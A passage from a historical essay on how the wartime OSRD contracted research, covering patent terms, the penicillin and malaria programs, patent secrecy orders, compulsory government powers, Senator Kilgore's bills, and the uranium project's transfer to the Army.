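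When a firm had already made progress on a problem, Kreeger favored hiring the second-best firm instead. He reasoned that the leader would probably finish its own work anyway, and the country would gain another team with experience in the field. This could be good policy in peacetime, but the NDRC would have been paying a less capable laboratory to catch up while the Army or Navy waited.

The Attorney General's report recommended that the government own the inventions from all the research it financed, except in emergencies when no qualified organization would accept those terms. The contractor could then keep the commercial rights to inventions to which it had already made a substantial contribution of its own. The government would get a free license, and the contractor would have to put the invention into adequate commercial use within a set time. In his statement on receiving the report,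 President Truman treated it as one of several studies that the government would use to work out a national policy (Truman Library, 1947).

The exception would have met most of the objections Stewart recorded, because it would have let a company keep an invention that grew out of its own earlier work. It was narrower than the long form, which also let a company patent an invention it had started from scratch with public money.

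## What else did firms and universities keep, and what did they give up?

Firms and universities that took on war research had more at stake than patents. A company could lose control of its business, lose its engineers to the Army, or have competitors learn how it made its products. The OSRD's contractors mostly avoided these losses, but they gave up a good deal of openness. For several years, many of their scientists could not publish their results or discuss them freely with colleagues on other projects, and some could not tell anyone about an invention they had tried to patent.

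"Private" can mean either that a company or university holds something or that the public cannot see it. A drug company's production method was usually private in both senses. The government held secret radar reports, but the public could not read them. A chemical company could own an invention, but its employees could still go to prison for disclosing it.

### What stayed in private hands

A contractor's duty to study a problem and report on it did not affect who owned or managed the company or university. In his 1946 foreword to Baxter's history, Bush wrote that the OSRD's success had depended on "extreme decentralization and great autonomy of individual units". He disliked government control of science on principle, so he was not a neutral judge, but the terms of the contracts support his claim.

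Researchers stayed on the contractor's payroll, and an OSRD office handled the draft deferments that helped to keep them there.

Companies also had background rights, meaning rights in inventions and know-how from before the contract. The two standard patent clauses covered inventions made under the contract, and the final report covered the assigned problem, so a radio manufacturer did not have to share its other research. The rule against profit applied only to the contracted research, so the firm could go on selling its regular products and funding its own research.

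The OSRD's standard contract terms did not promise contractors the production orders they hoped for, because the Army and Navy placed those orders. Contractors had a chance to win them because of how the OSRD moved devices out of the laboratory. According to Gross and Sampat, its Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer that could make enough units for a field test (perhaps one radar set, or thousands of rockets) and expand production if the test succeeded.

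### Natural penicillin

In the summer of 1941, the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat a single patient. Scientists already knew the molecule, so no company could expect a strong patent on the drug itself. A company's advantage was in its methods for growing the mold that produces penicillin and extracting the drug, so it had good reason to keep those methods from its competitors.

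In October 1941 Bush met the research directors of Merck, Pfizer, Lederle and Squibb and tried to persuade them to join a cooperative program. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, recounts that three of the firms would not commit to sharing information. Merck was willing but worried about the antitrust laws, which restrict agreements between competitors. At a second meeting, in December, Merck said it would share information if the Justice Department allowed it. The others agreed only to send the CMR periodic reports, which the committee could circulate at its discretion.

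The CMR negotiated waivers to protect cooperating firms from antitrust scrutiny. In 1942 Merck and Squibb agreed to exchange all their research and production information and to own any inventions jointly. Pfizer joined them that year, and the agreement lasted until 1945. Other firms could join only if they had already made a definite contribution to solving the problem.

None of the four companies took an OSRD contract for this work; they paid for it themselves. Sampat suggests this may have been because they disliked the short-form patent clause or feared government control. The CMR therefore had to rely on persuasion. Bush complained in a letter that the companies had cooperated only "after a fashion" and had not made their manufacturing processes generally available. But he also thought it hardly fair to ask firms that had borne the burden of development to give their knowledge away to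 new manufacturers. Albert Elder coordinated penicillin production for the War Production Board, the agency that directed wartime industry. He later wrote that a free exchange of information would have brought faster progress.

Bush's complaint deserves some weight because he usually defended the companies' rights. But neither he nor Elder could say how much the secrecy slowed the work, and production still grew very quickly. The board eventually recruited 20 firms. Monthly output rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough to treat roughly 650,000 patients, and the cost of producing 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. The government's price for penicillin covered the firms' costs plus a profit, so companies that had paid for their own research could earn the money back from production.

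### Synthetic penicillin

The CMR thought mass production was more likely if chemists could synthesize penicillin instead of growing it from mold. This raised a larger patent problem, because a company that found a practical synthesis could patent it and perhaps control the supply. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) quotes a warning from the British ambassador in Washington that a patent owner might block an important step in production or "levy extortionate tribute" on the drug.

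Nine companies, two universities and a Department of Agriculture laboratory took part in the synthesis program. Sampat writes that the CMR funded all of them, but this is hard to reconcile with the token contracts it gave to firms already doing the research, which provided no money. The money may have gone mainly to the universities and to firms with less work under way.

Companies in the program had to send progress reports to the OSRD. The agency shared general information with the other participants but held back details that would have compromised a firm's commercial position. It could also inspect the contractors' work and records.

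Some firms had already spent their own money on synthesis, so the CMR waived the short form for them. Instead, the government took a license to the contractors' patents, including those from before the contract, and could require contractors to license their patents to one another. If one firm had patented the first half of a synthesis and another the second half, neither could have sold the drug without the other's permission. The government could have ordered each to license the other, and Bush would have had the final say on the royalties. He said he would try to balance "reasonable profits" and "reasonable prices".

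These terms reached much further into background rights than the standard clauses did. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes the American policy as effectively compulsory licensing. That fairly describes the government's powers, but the companies had accepted them by contract. In return, each company could learn from its competitors and might gain access to their patents. The largest firms may also have bargained for their own terms. The Wellcome Collection's archive record *Anglo-American Agreement* lists a copy of the government's agreement with Squibb, dated December 1943, and a form of contract for firms other than Squibb, Merck and Pfizer.

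Officials also controlled the exchange of findings with Britain. Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943) quotes Edward Mellanby, the secretary of Britain's Medical Research Council, on a proposal that Merck, Squibb and a group of British drug firms send all their results to the council instead of privately to each other. The council would distribute them only to chemists who had accepted the scheme. According to Wellcome Collection, the reports that reached Britain between April 1944 and October 1945 included numbered ones from Merck, Squibb and Cornell. Companies in both countries could now read one another's findings, which were still unavailable to the public.

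Nobody found a practical way to synthesize penicillin during the war, so Bush never had to set a royalty, and his promise of a fair balance was never tested. A postwar agreement divided the patent rights among the participating firms and gave the American and British governments free licenses. The wartime research later helped chemists develop the semisynthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

### Malaria drugs

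The search for malaria drugs took more than 20 percent of the CMR's budget, far more than penicillin did. Quinine, the standard treatment, came from tree bark, and Japan cut off nearly all the American supply when it seized Java in 1942. The main substitute was atabrine, a German drug that American firms had learned to copy. The American version had unpleasant side effects, and some people suspected that the German patent's description of the drug or how to make it was deliberately wrong.

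The CMR therefore looked for something better among the compounds that companies and universities already had or could make. Its program tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. To avoid wasting effort, its staff needed to know what each laboratory was working on. But a company that revealed a promising compound risked giving its competitors a starting point for similar drugs. So the program created categories of information that let a company with a commercial interest in a compound submit it "in confidence".

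Officials disagreed about how far to extend this protection. Bush and Richards, the CMR's chairman, wanted the program to share and disclose more, and Richards did not want companies to profit unduly from public research. William Mansfield Clark, who led the malaria program, emphasized protecting the firms more because he wanted them to keep cooperating. Many of the firms had signed no formal contract, perhaps again because of the short form. Clark's caution made sense, since a company without a contract could presumably just stop sending compounds. The OSRD also had no general right to inspect such a company's records, although it had that right in the synthetic penicillin program.

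The program's final survey included information on compounds from over 100 firms and institutions. But atabrine was the drug that mattered during the war. CMR-funded research showed that it was relatively nontoxic and established better doses, and malaria among the troops fell sharply by 1944. Chloroquine, which the program had studied, became a major treatment only after the war. Wider disclosure might have brought chloroquine into use sooner, but it might also have led companies to withhold compounds, and it is unclear from the record which effect would have been stronger.

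### Publication, contact and staff

Academic scientists normally make their reputations by publishing, but much of the OSRD's research went into technical reports for the government. Gross and Sampat attribute 2,500 scientific articles to the whole agency, while Sampat attributes nearly 2,500 publications and only 81 patents to the CMR's contracts alone. If these figures cover the same articles, almost all of them came from medical research, although the weapons branch spent about ten times as much.

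Some of the restrictions outlasted the war. The Office of Naval Research's *Catalog of OSRD Reports* itself carried an Espionage Act warning, and only authorized people could borrow the reports it listed. Other work came out sooner, including some 28 volumes that the Radiation Laboratory compiled on its research, which a commercial publisher began to issue in 1947. UNT Libraries' *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection* describes tens of thousands of reports and other items at the Library of Congress, some of them open from the start and the rest since declassified.

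Secrecy also limited contact within the OSRD. Divisions working on related problems could share members but exchange only the information that the work required. This was awkward for projects that fell between two divisions, such as aiming guns by radar. When someone suggested dividing the growing Radiation Laboratory among several universities, the NDRC refused, partly because the move would have made security and coordination harder. The scientists therefore stayed in one place, where they could talk to one another.

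The American rules were still loose by comparison with Japan's. Baxter writes that the Japanese Army and Navy distrusted civilian scientists and told them so little that they "groped in the dark". He also cites a representative of a large German electrical firm who complained that only one of its engineers had seen the firm's best radar set in operation. Even allowing for Baxter's interest in such contrasts, these are specific complaints, and at least one came from inside the enemy's own industry. (The Army later imposed much stricter secrecy on the bomb project.)

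Firms and universities also gave up some control over their best people. The OSRD drew them into government problems and central laboratories. It also sent researchers to military bases and battlefronts, because troops sometimes tested new equipment badly or misused it when no expert was there. But according to Bush, most of the scientists had returned to their peacetime work by January 1946.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

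On July 1, 1940, Congress let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret for as long as disclosure might endanger "the public safety or defense". The law applied whether or not the OSRD had paid for the research.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) describes how the secrecy orders worked. A patent examiner who thought an application related to national defense sent it to a special office, where staff from the War Department, the War Production Board, the OSRD and the Petroleum Administration for War reviewed it. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and sent the applicant an order that forbade disclosure without permission and suggested offering the invention to the government. The applicant could seek payment for government use only if the Patent Office eventually granted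 a patent.

The wartime law gave patent applicants no right to appeal a secrecy order. An applicant who broke an order lost the patent rights and, from 1941, could also face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. One reviewer could impose secrecy, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. An official of the time admitted to a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave an order in place.

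The Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, covering roughly one in 25 wartime patent applications. In the category that included radar, they covered between a quarter and a third. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

Gross used this mass release to study the orders' effects. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government records and left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which had stayed secret. He first looked at companies and other patent owners that had patents from before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order during the war. He compared their patenting before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. Those with the highest share were more likely to stop patenting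 in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small patent owners and from those without OSRD contracts.

Patent records cannot show whether these firms had stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross leans toward the first explanation because the small firms changed more, whereas he would expect large firms to find it easier to protect inventions as trade secrets.

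Gross then examined whether secrecy had held back later inventors. He compared secret patents filed in 1940, which could stay secret for five years, with those filed in 1945, which were usually released within months. He measured each group against other patents from the same year and field, counting how often later patents cited them. A simple comparison of secret patents with others would have been misleading, because reviewers tended to pick important inventions for secrecy. Among patents from outside the OSRD's contractors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later work more than it prevented it. The evidence is incomplete because printed patents did not list citations until 1947.

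The orders also seem to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's chemical catalogs for 572 new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents never reviewed for secrecy appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This evidence comes from one company, but it fits the orders' purpose. The use of terms from secret patents in books and other patents also jumped only as the war was ending. However, ordinary military classification was hiding much of the same technology, so the secrecy orders do not explain all of the delay.

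Bush reported that OSRD contractors also complained, fearing that foreign companies would reach the world market first. National Cash Register risked losing its British rights because it could not pursue an application that the American order had frozen. Yet Gross found that the orders had no detectable effect on later citations of the contractors' patents, probably because contractors already had a government customer and could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers. A small company outside the OSRD might have had no such customer, in which case it could earn little or nothing from its invention until the order ended.

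## Why contracts, when the government could compel?

During the war, the government could impose secrecy orders on inventors who had never signed anything with it. It could also order a factory to make weapons, take it over if the owner refused, decide who received scarce materials, cut patent royalties and draft men into the Army. The OSRD still got its research by agreement, partly because the NDRC chose contracts before Congress had granted most of these powers. The powers also suited factories and soldiers better than laboratories.

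### Compulsory orders and seizures

The government's most direct power over companies was in section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the conscription law that the U.S. Congress (1940) enacted on September 16. Section 9 let the president, acting through the War or Navy Department, order any firm to supply a product or material that it usually made or could make. The firm had to fill the order before all others, at a price the department's secretary considered reasonable. If it refused, the president could immediately seize its plant and have the Army or Navy run it, and the people in charge of the firm could face three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The government had to pay the owner fair compensation, including rent for the plant.

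Roosevelt restricted the two departments' use of this power. In a letter reproduced by the American Presidency Project, he required them to submit every proposed order to the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense, an early mobilization body. They had to explain why compulsion was necessary and include the views of the Army and Navy Munitions Board.

After Pearl Harbor, Congress added two War Powers Acts. The first, passed in December 1941, made contracting easier by letting the president free war agencies from many of the usual rules on government contracts. The second, passed in March 1942, was more coercive. It let the president allocate any material or facility that defense needs had made scarce, and it extended the government's power to take property. It also let federal regulators make trucking companies share their equipment, terminals, warehouses and garages (U.S.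 Congress, 1942).

The Royalty Adjustment Act, passed in October 1942, let the head of a government department lower the royalty a supplier paid to a patent owner if the department thought it excessive. The owner could then sue the government for fair compensation but could not hold up production.

Government control of materials affected far more businesses than seizure did. The War Production Board issued priority ratings that gave companies better access to scarce goods, but accepting them weakened a company's case against being seized. The mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward obtained tens of thousands of ratings by describing itself as essential to the war. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) recounts how Attorney General Francis Biddle cited those ratings in 1944 as evidence that the government could take over the company.

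Waxman and Weitzman count more than four dozen wartime seizures of companies during labor disputes, usually companies that made war materials. Labor trouble was the main cause of seizures throughout the first half of the century, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. The War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943, or Smith-Connally Act, extended the president's power to seize plants, mines and other production facilities. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes it as a response to some 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and the late summer of 1942. Presidents could cite the act together with section 9, as the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9593* does to take over a plywood company.

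One of the seized companies, Ken-Rad of Owensboro, Kentucky, made radio tubes, a field close to the OSRD's. The president's order, quoted in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 1944), said that a labor disturbance threatened to interrupt production at its plants. The government wanted to keep existing production going, not to get new research out of Ken-Rad's engineers.

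None of these accounts mentions the seizure of a research laboratory. The usual reason for a seizure, a strike that stopped the output of war goods, was unlikely in a university physics department. Section 9 also covered products and materials made in manufacturing plants, and it did not name laboratories. The Smith-Connally Act may have applied more broadly. When Montgomery Ward challenged its seizure, an appeals court held that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The government might have used that reading to argue that the Radiation Laboratory, which built small batches of radar sets, was a production facility too. No court had to decide that question. The Supreme Court had the appeals court's judgment set aside after the government returned the company's property in October 1945.

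The Montgomery Ward case also shows how little a government may gain by occupying a business whose managers will not cooperate. Roosevelt ordered the seizure in April 1944, after the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused to renew a union contract. Soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office, but he could still run most of the business by telephone. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had objected to using soldiers as store clerks when the Army needed them for the war. About 60 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll thought the seizure was a mistake, and the government gave the company back in less than two weeks. When another strike broke out that December, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities.

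### The draft

The draft gave the government more power over laboratories than section 9 did, because it applied to their staff. Baxter calls finding and keeping scientists the hardest administrative problem the OSRD and its contractors faced. They competed with makers of explosives, synthetic rubber, aviation fuel and electronics, and with the technical branches of the armed services, while 14 million men entered the forces. A 1941 estimate put the number of American physicists at only 6,800. Even this was too high, because it relied on people's own descriptions of their abilities and included many who could not do research.

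The 1940 act allowed the government to defer men whose work was necessary to "the national health, safety, or interest". But it prohibited deferments for whole occupations or for everyone at a particular plant or institution, so MIT could not obtain a general deferment for the Radiation Laboratory's staff. Someone had to make a case for each physicist to a local board of at least three civilians, whose decision was final unless an appeal board overturned it.

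The OSRD's Scientific Personnel Office helped contractors with deferment cases. War research gave a laboratory a good argument for keeping its younger staff, which it would have lost by giving up its contract. But the OSRD could not grant deferments itself. In the spring of 1944 the Army needed more young men, and draft boards began to call up scientists under 26 whom their laboratories considered irreplaceable. Time reported that Bush kept quiet in public, while the secretary of the American Chemical Society cried "Sabotage!" *Yankee Scientist*, Time's profile of Bush from the same weeks, reported that Roosevelt had promised the society he would try to keep young scientists at their jobs.

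The draft probably did more to keep junior scientists in the laboratories than to bring in their leaders. Most of the top physicists had joined before Pearl Harbor, and many were presumably too old for the Army to want. For a young man, the alternative to war research might be combat, so he was less free to refuse the work than his university was to refuse an OSRD contract.

Baxter writes that Bush, Conant and many of their OSRD colleagues favored compulsion of this sort through a National Service Act, which would have let the government direct civilians into essential work. Conant had even arranged for a section to be added to the first version of the 1940 draft bill. Congress never passed a National Service Act.

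### Senator Kilgore's alternative

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted to replace much of this system with a single office with far stronger powers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Whose Drugs Are These?* traces his proposals to a distrust of large corporations rather than an interest in science. Kilgore thought big firms were getting too many war contracts while small businesses and independent inventors had too little to do. He also feared large firms would use their patents to block production and strengthen their monopolies.

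Other politicians shared Kilgore's worry about patents. In April 1942 Roosevelt wrote to Senator Homer Bone that patents were "the keys to technology" and that he hoped Bone's committee would help the government form a wise policy on them. *American War Plans* (1942), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported the letter alongside Senator Joseph O'Mahoney's claim that the United States could make all the steel it needed if it could use processes "tied up by patents".

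Kilgore's Technology Mobilization Act of 1942 would have created an office responsible for everything from research to production. The office would have taken a census of scientific and technical workers and drafted those it needed. It would have collected and shared technical information and paid for research and production. If a patent created a bottleneck, the office could have forced the owner to license it to other firms for reasonable compensation.

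At hearings late in 1942, witnesses complained that the government was concentrating its contracts and wasting manpower. Some of these complaints plainly applied to the OSRD, though the witnesses did not attack it directly. Kilgore remarked that he had heard of people privately patenting ideas from government-financed laboratories, but admitted he did not know whether it was true. Many OSRD contractors did this, and the long-form clause allowed it.

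The bill had supporters among businesses, inventors and government officials, but its broad powers drew strong criticism. In 1943 Kilgore replaced it with a milder Science Mobilization Act, and Representative Wright Patman introduced a companion bill in the House. The new version proposed an independent agency to finance research and help people share information. Kilgore dropped the general power to force patent owners to grant licenses. Instead, the public would own every patent from government-funded research since the start of the war, and the agency would make the inventions widely available.

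Supporters of this bill talked mostly about who would benefit from public research. Thurman Arnold, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the government had to fund research because private companies would not spread the results widely. Vice President Henry Wallace said that every business should have full access to discoveries made at government expense. The columnist Drew Pearson asked whether radar would go to the public or be "bottled up by one or two big companies".

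Industrialists, trade groups and scientific societies joined the debate over the following months. Some scientists welcomed the prospect of more money, but others expected officials to micromanage their work and did not trust Kilgore to protect their independence. Many critics thought the OSRD was doing well and saw no reason to change it. Some witnesses warned that firms might stay out of war research if the government claimed everything that came from it.

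Bush set out his objections in a long public letter to Kilgore, reprinted as *A letter on the Kilgore bill from Vannevar Bush* (1944). As *Issues in Science and Technology* summarizes it, he thought it dangerous to throw a "monkey wrench" into a system that was working. He also defended the firms' claim to inventions that built on their own earlier work. He predicted "a storm of controversy" over the patent provisions and asked Congress to postpone any radical change until after the war.

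The objection about timing was strong because the bill applied to patents from the beginning of the war, so it would have overturned terms that firms had bargained for before they put their engineers on government problems. Bush was defending his own agency, but he conceded in the letter that nobody had yet found a fully adequate way to handle such patent rights for the public's benefit.

Congress enacted neither bill. In 1944 Kilgore turned to peacetime research and drafted a bill for a National Science Foundation. This one let a company keep the rights to an invention in which it had already invested substantial money of its own. Bush answered in 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that proposed public money for basic research under the direction of scientists. The law that President Truman signed in 1950 was closer to Bush's plan, and its only provision on patents was that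 the foundation should protect the public interest.

Kilgore's first bill was therefore the only one of the three that would have drafted scientists and forced companies to license patents across the whole economy. He dropped those provisions within a year, while the war was still on. By then the OSRD had a string of successes, so the bill's failure does not show that Congress would have rejected compulsion in 1940.

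### Why the OSRD used contracts

The NDRC decided to use contracts on July 2, 1940, eleven weeks before section 9 became law, so it could not have weighed one against the other. The politics of that summer also favored an arrangement that needed no new legislation. NIST's *World War II Research* notes that Roosevelt approved the NDRC "without fanfare", while Congress passed the draft over violent protests. A bill to conscript laboratories would have had to pass Congress while the country was still at peace.

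That does not explain why the government continued with contracts after it had gained stronger powers. One reason is that section 9 let a department order a product of a stated kind, quantity and quality, which did not suit research on a device that did not yet exist. The NDRC would also have had to ask the War or Navy Department to issue the order. Even if the Army had then occupied a reluctant company's laboratory, section 9 did not require the company's engineers to stay or to be inventive.

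The dates of the first chemistry contracts are good evidence, independent of anyone's memories, that contracts were fast. However, they do not show how quickly a compulsory system would have worked. Contracts saved less time in fields such as radar, where no suitable laboratory existed.

The need for willing experts is also well supported, because officials negotiated when firms with scarce knowledge refused their requests. The NDRC gave better terms to the firms that refused its first patent clause. Section 9 became law during that dispute, but Gross and Sampat do not mention any threat to use it. The CMR likewise relied on persuasion when drug companies would not share their production methods.

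Bush also claimed that compulsion would have produced worse research. In his 1946 foreword to Baxter's history, he wrote that scientists, officers and industrialists could have worked together only "artificially and ineffectively" under orders from above. He had told a congressional committee in 1945 that research succeeds almost in direct proportion to its freedom from production pressures and traditional approaches. This is plausible, but Bush ran the system himself, and nobody measured whether he was right. Baxter's account of Germany gives the claim some support. Germany released several thousand of its drafted scientists to laboratories only in 1943, too late to have much effect. But Germany also expected a short war and had rival agencies that did not cooperate, so compulsion alone does not explain its failure.

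Bush's politics help explain why he defended the system, but they explain less about why it began. According to the National Academies, he believed a research organization should get its money directly from Congress and not take direction from an agency with other responsibilities. Those principles would have protected researchers from the Army and Navy, and they are compatible with public money and a strong civilian agency. Bush also did not oppose all state power over industry and science. His committee's original patent clause gave the government sole control over inventions, and he supported a law to direct civilian labor.

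The people who ran the OSRD often attributed its success to shared purpose. Conant later said that people "outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle", and Gross and Sampat think that a sense of common purpose brought in the best scientists. With more than 10 million men conscripted, almost every scientist would have known someone in uniform. But Pearl Harbor came too late to explain the choice of contracts or the first wave of volunteers. The fall of France and the bombing of Britain may have moved many scientists before then, as they had moved Conant, but the evidence for motives comes mostly from participants' recollections. Patriotism also influenced whether companies would help more than it influenced what they would agree to, as the guarded cooperation of the penicillin firms shows.

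## Why did the uranium project pass to the Army?

The OSRD normally stopped short of full-scale production. Its contractors developed a radar set or a rocket, and the Army or Navy ordered it from manufacturers while the researchers carried on under their civilian contracts. The uranium project also started as a handful of small research contracts, but the Army took over building its factories in 1942 and its research contracts in 1943. Bush himself had proposed, less than two weeks after the United States entered the war, that the Army build the factories.

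### From laboratory measurements to factories

Physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms can undergo fission, splitting and releasing a large amount of energy. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the OSRD's uranium section, later wrote the government's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He recalled that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that a small group of foreign-born colleagues, centered on Leo Szilard, prompted most of the early efforts to get government support.

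In October 1939 the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The NDRC absorbed this committee in June 1940, and that fall it placed contracts with several universities and two federal agencies to measure the basic constants of fission. The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. They asked a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in the subject to review it, according to Gross and Sampat. The group recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but thought useful results would probably take years. Briggs then asked for three times as much money and wrote more than a dozen new contracts, but the total was still only a few hundred thousand dollars.

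By the fall of 1941, British and American results had convinced many of the physicists that a bomb was feasible. Bush took the question to Roosevelt that October and warned that the case rested on laboratory data alone, but Roosevelt told him to proceed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the president's approval of Army involvement to October 9, so the Army was part of the plan from the start of the serious effort.

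Bush now removed uranium from the NDRC and put it under his own supervision. On December 6, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an "all out" effort to the reorganized Section S-1. Harold Urey at Columbia, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Arthur Compton at Chicago directed the research as program chiefs. A separate Planning Board of engineers prepared for the factories.

The hardest task was to make enough explosive material. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The useful form, uranium-235, makes up less than one percent and is chemically identical, so the OSRD's contractors had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. They tried pushing a uranium gas through porous barriers (diffusion), spinning it (the centrifuge) and bending the paths of charged uranium atoms with magnets (the electromagnetic method).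 The alternative was to make plutonium, a new element that physicists also expected to explode. It forms inside a "pile", a stack of uranium with either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons that split the atoms.

According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Conant estimated in February 1942 that the OSRD could pursue all five of these methods at full speed until the end of the year for $10 million to $17 million. Individual contracts were still small. A list attached to *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, from early 1942, includes $12,000 for Westinghouse to build an experimental centrifuge. But on May 14 Conant told Bush that the five methods were about equally likely to succeed, and that taking all of them to production would mean committing $500 million.

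Bush and Conant sent a plan to expand the project to the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff on June 13, and Roosevelt approved it a few days later. The Army's Corps of Engineers would handle engineering design, materials, sites and production process development. Bush arranged for the Corps to receive $54 million, about 60 percent of the proposed 1943 budget. Section S-1 kept roughly $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

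On June 18 the Army told Colonel James Marshall to form an engineer district for the work, later named the Manhattan District. On September 17 the secretary of war put Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the Army's part. The OSRD kept the research contracts until May 1, 1943, when the Army took those over too.

### Why the dates differ

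Writers date the transfer differently because it happened in stages. Picker (2014), retelling a statement by Secretary of War Stimson, puts it in June 1942. Andrew Jewett's encyclopedia entry, *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, puts it in late 1942. The Department of Energy says that by December the program had progressed far enough for the Army to take full responsibility. Gross and Sampat use May 1, 1943.

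The Smyth Report accounts for all these dates by describing a period of joint control from the summer of 1942 through April 1943. The best date for the transfer therefore depends on the question. The Army controlled most of the planned spending from June 1942, but a university physicist could have worked under an OSRD contract until May 1943. Even after that, the OSRD signed several contracts on subjects in which the Army wanted to hide its interest.

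Gross and Sampat count over 100 OSRD contracts on fission by the time of the transfer, held by nearly 50 contractors and worth $19 million. The Department of Energy's figures for NDRC and OSRD appropriations total only about $15 million. The first figure may be the value of the contracts and the second the money set aside for them, but neither source explains the gap. The Army's $2.2 billion was more than 100 times either total. Within the OSRD, the uranium program had been smaller than radar, on which the agency had spent $28 million by April 1943.

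### Factories before proof

The transfer of construction fits the OSRD's usual practice of leaving production to the services. On December 16, 1941, Bush met Vice President Henry Wallace and Stimson, two members of the small group that set uranium policy. Bush estimated that the physics, the engineering plans and the pilot plants would cost $4 million or $5 million, and said the Army should take over once full-scale construction began. He made the same proposal to Roosevelt in his letter a few months later. Bush had decided on the transfer before the OSRD had tried to build anything large, so it cannot have been a response to failure.

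The order of the work was more unusual. With radar, the laboratory could test a set on the roof before anyone built a production line. In June 1942 Bush and Conant reported that four ways of making the explosive looked feasible, though the centrifuge was becoming less promising, and that nobody could yet say which was best. They thought it unsafe to rely on one, partly because Germany might be ahead. The country therefore had to design several very expensive factories at once, knowing that some might be useless.

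Little had been settled six months later. The National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush signed on December 15, raised the desirable size of a bomb from between 5 and 10 kilograms of explosive to between 15 and 25, which meant larger plants. It recommended starting on a diffusion plant of 4,600 units before a ten-unit version had been tested. Physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95 percent or better, but they could become more certain only by making about 13 kilograms of it, and the government had to build much of the plant to do that.

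The OSRD was poorly suited to building at full scale because its contracts typically ran for six months and paid for studies. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush and Conant turned to the Army because construction on that scale was beyond the S-1 Committee's means. Construction was the regular work of the Army's Corps of Engineers. This explanation for the transfer has the best support in documents from the time.

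### Materials, money and secrecy

The project also needed steel, machinery and skilled workers that other war programs wanted. The June 1942 report warned that the project could not move quickly without interfering with those programs. In December Bush's committee said more bluntly that without the highest priorities nobody could predict when bombs would be ready, and that the delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort. The Manhattan District (1947), in a history of its priorities program, likewise says that the pace of its work depended to a great extent on priorities.

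Moving to the Army did not by itself get the project the priority it needed. Marshall had been working on the new district for three months when Groves arrived, and according to the Nuclear Museum, Groves secured a higher priority rating within two days. In December the committee was still asking for the highest rating. An Army officer was probably better placed than a civilian agency to press for it, but the project also competed with the Army's other needs, and only people at the top of the government could decide which came first.

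Hiding the cost is a plausible reason that the documents support less well. The December report estimated the whole program at about $400 million, nearly three times the OSRD's budget for that year. Some $85 million had already come from construction funds under the chief of the Corps of Engineers. The committee wanted him to be able to sign contracts for more than he had available, pay for them out of any money he controlled, and get it back later. This would certainly have made the spending harder to notice. But the committee presented it as a way to start work before more money arrived, and it recommended that Roosevelt include at least $315 million in his estimates to Congress early in 1943. What the report shows is that the Army had a large pool of construction money to borrow from. Concealment may have been a welcome side effect. (The estimate was also far too low, since the Army eventually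 spent more than five times as much.)

Secrecy is a better-supported explanation, though the support comes mostly from later histories. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a counterintelligence history on the Federation of American Scientists website, says that the program's leaders turned to the Army partly because they believed it was best prepared to keep the work secret. *The Manhattan Project* gives a similar account, in which the need for security favored one of the armed forces and the need for construction favored the Corps of Engineers in particular.

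Secrecy can explain why Bush preferred the Army to a civilian construction agency, but not why a civilian laboratory could not have kept its research contract. The OSRD was already keeping secrets. Section S-1 began using code words in December 1941, calling plutonium "copper" and uranium-235 "magnesium". Smyth writes that the records of the period often did not mention the bomb. The radar program was also secret, and it stayed with the OSRD throughout the war. When the Army later needed to disguise its interest in a subject, the civilian OSRD was the better cover.

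### Command, and why the research followed

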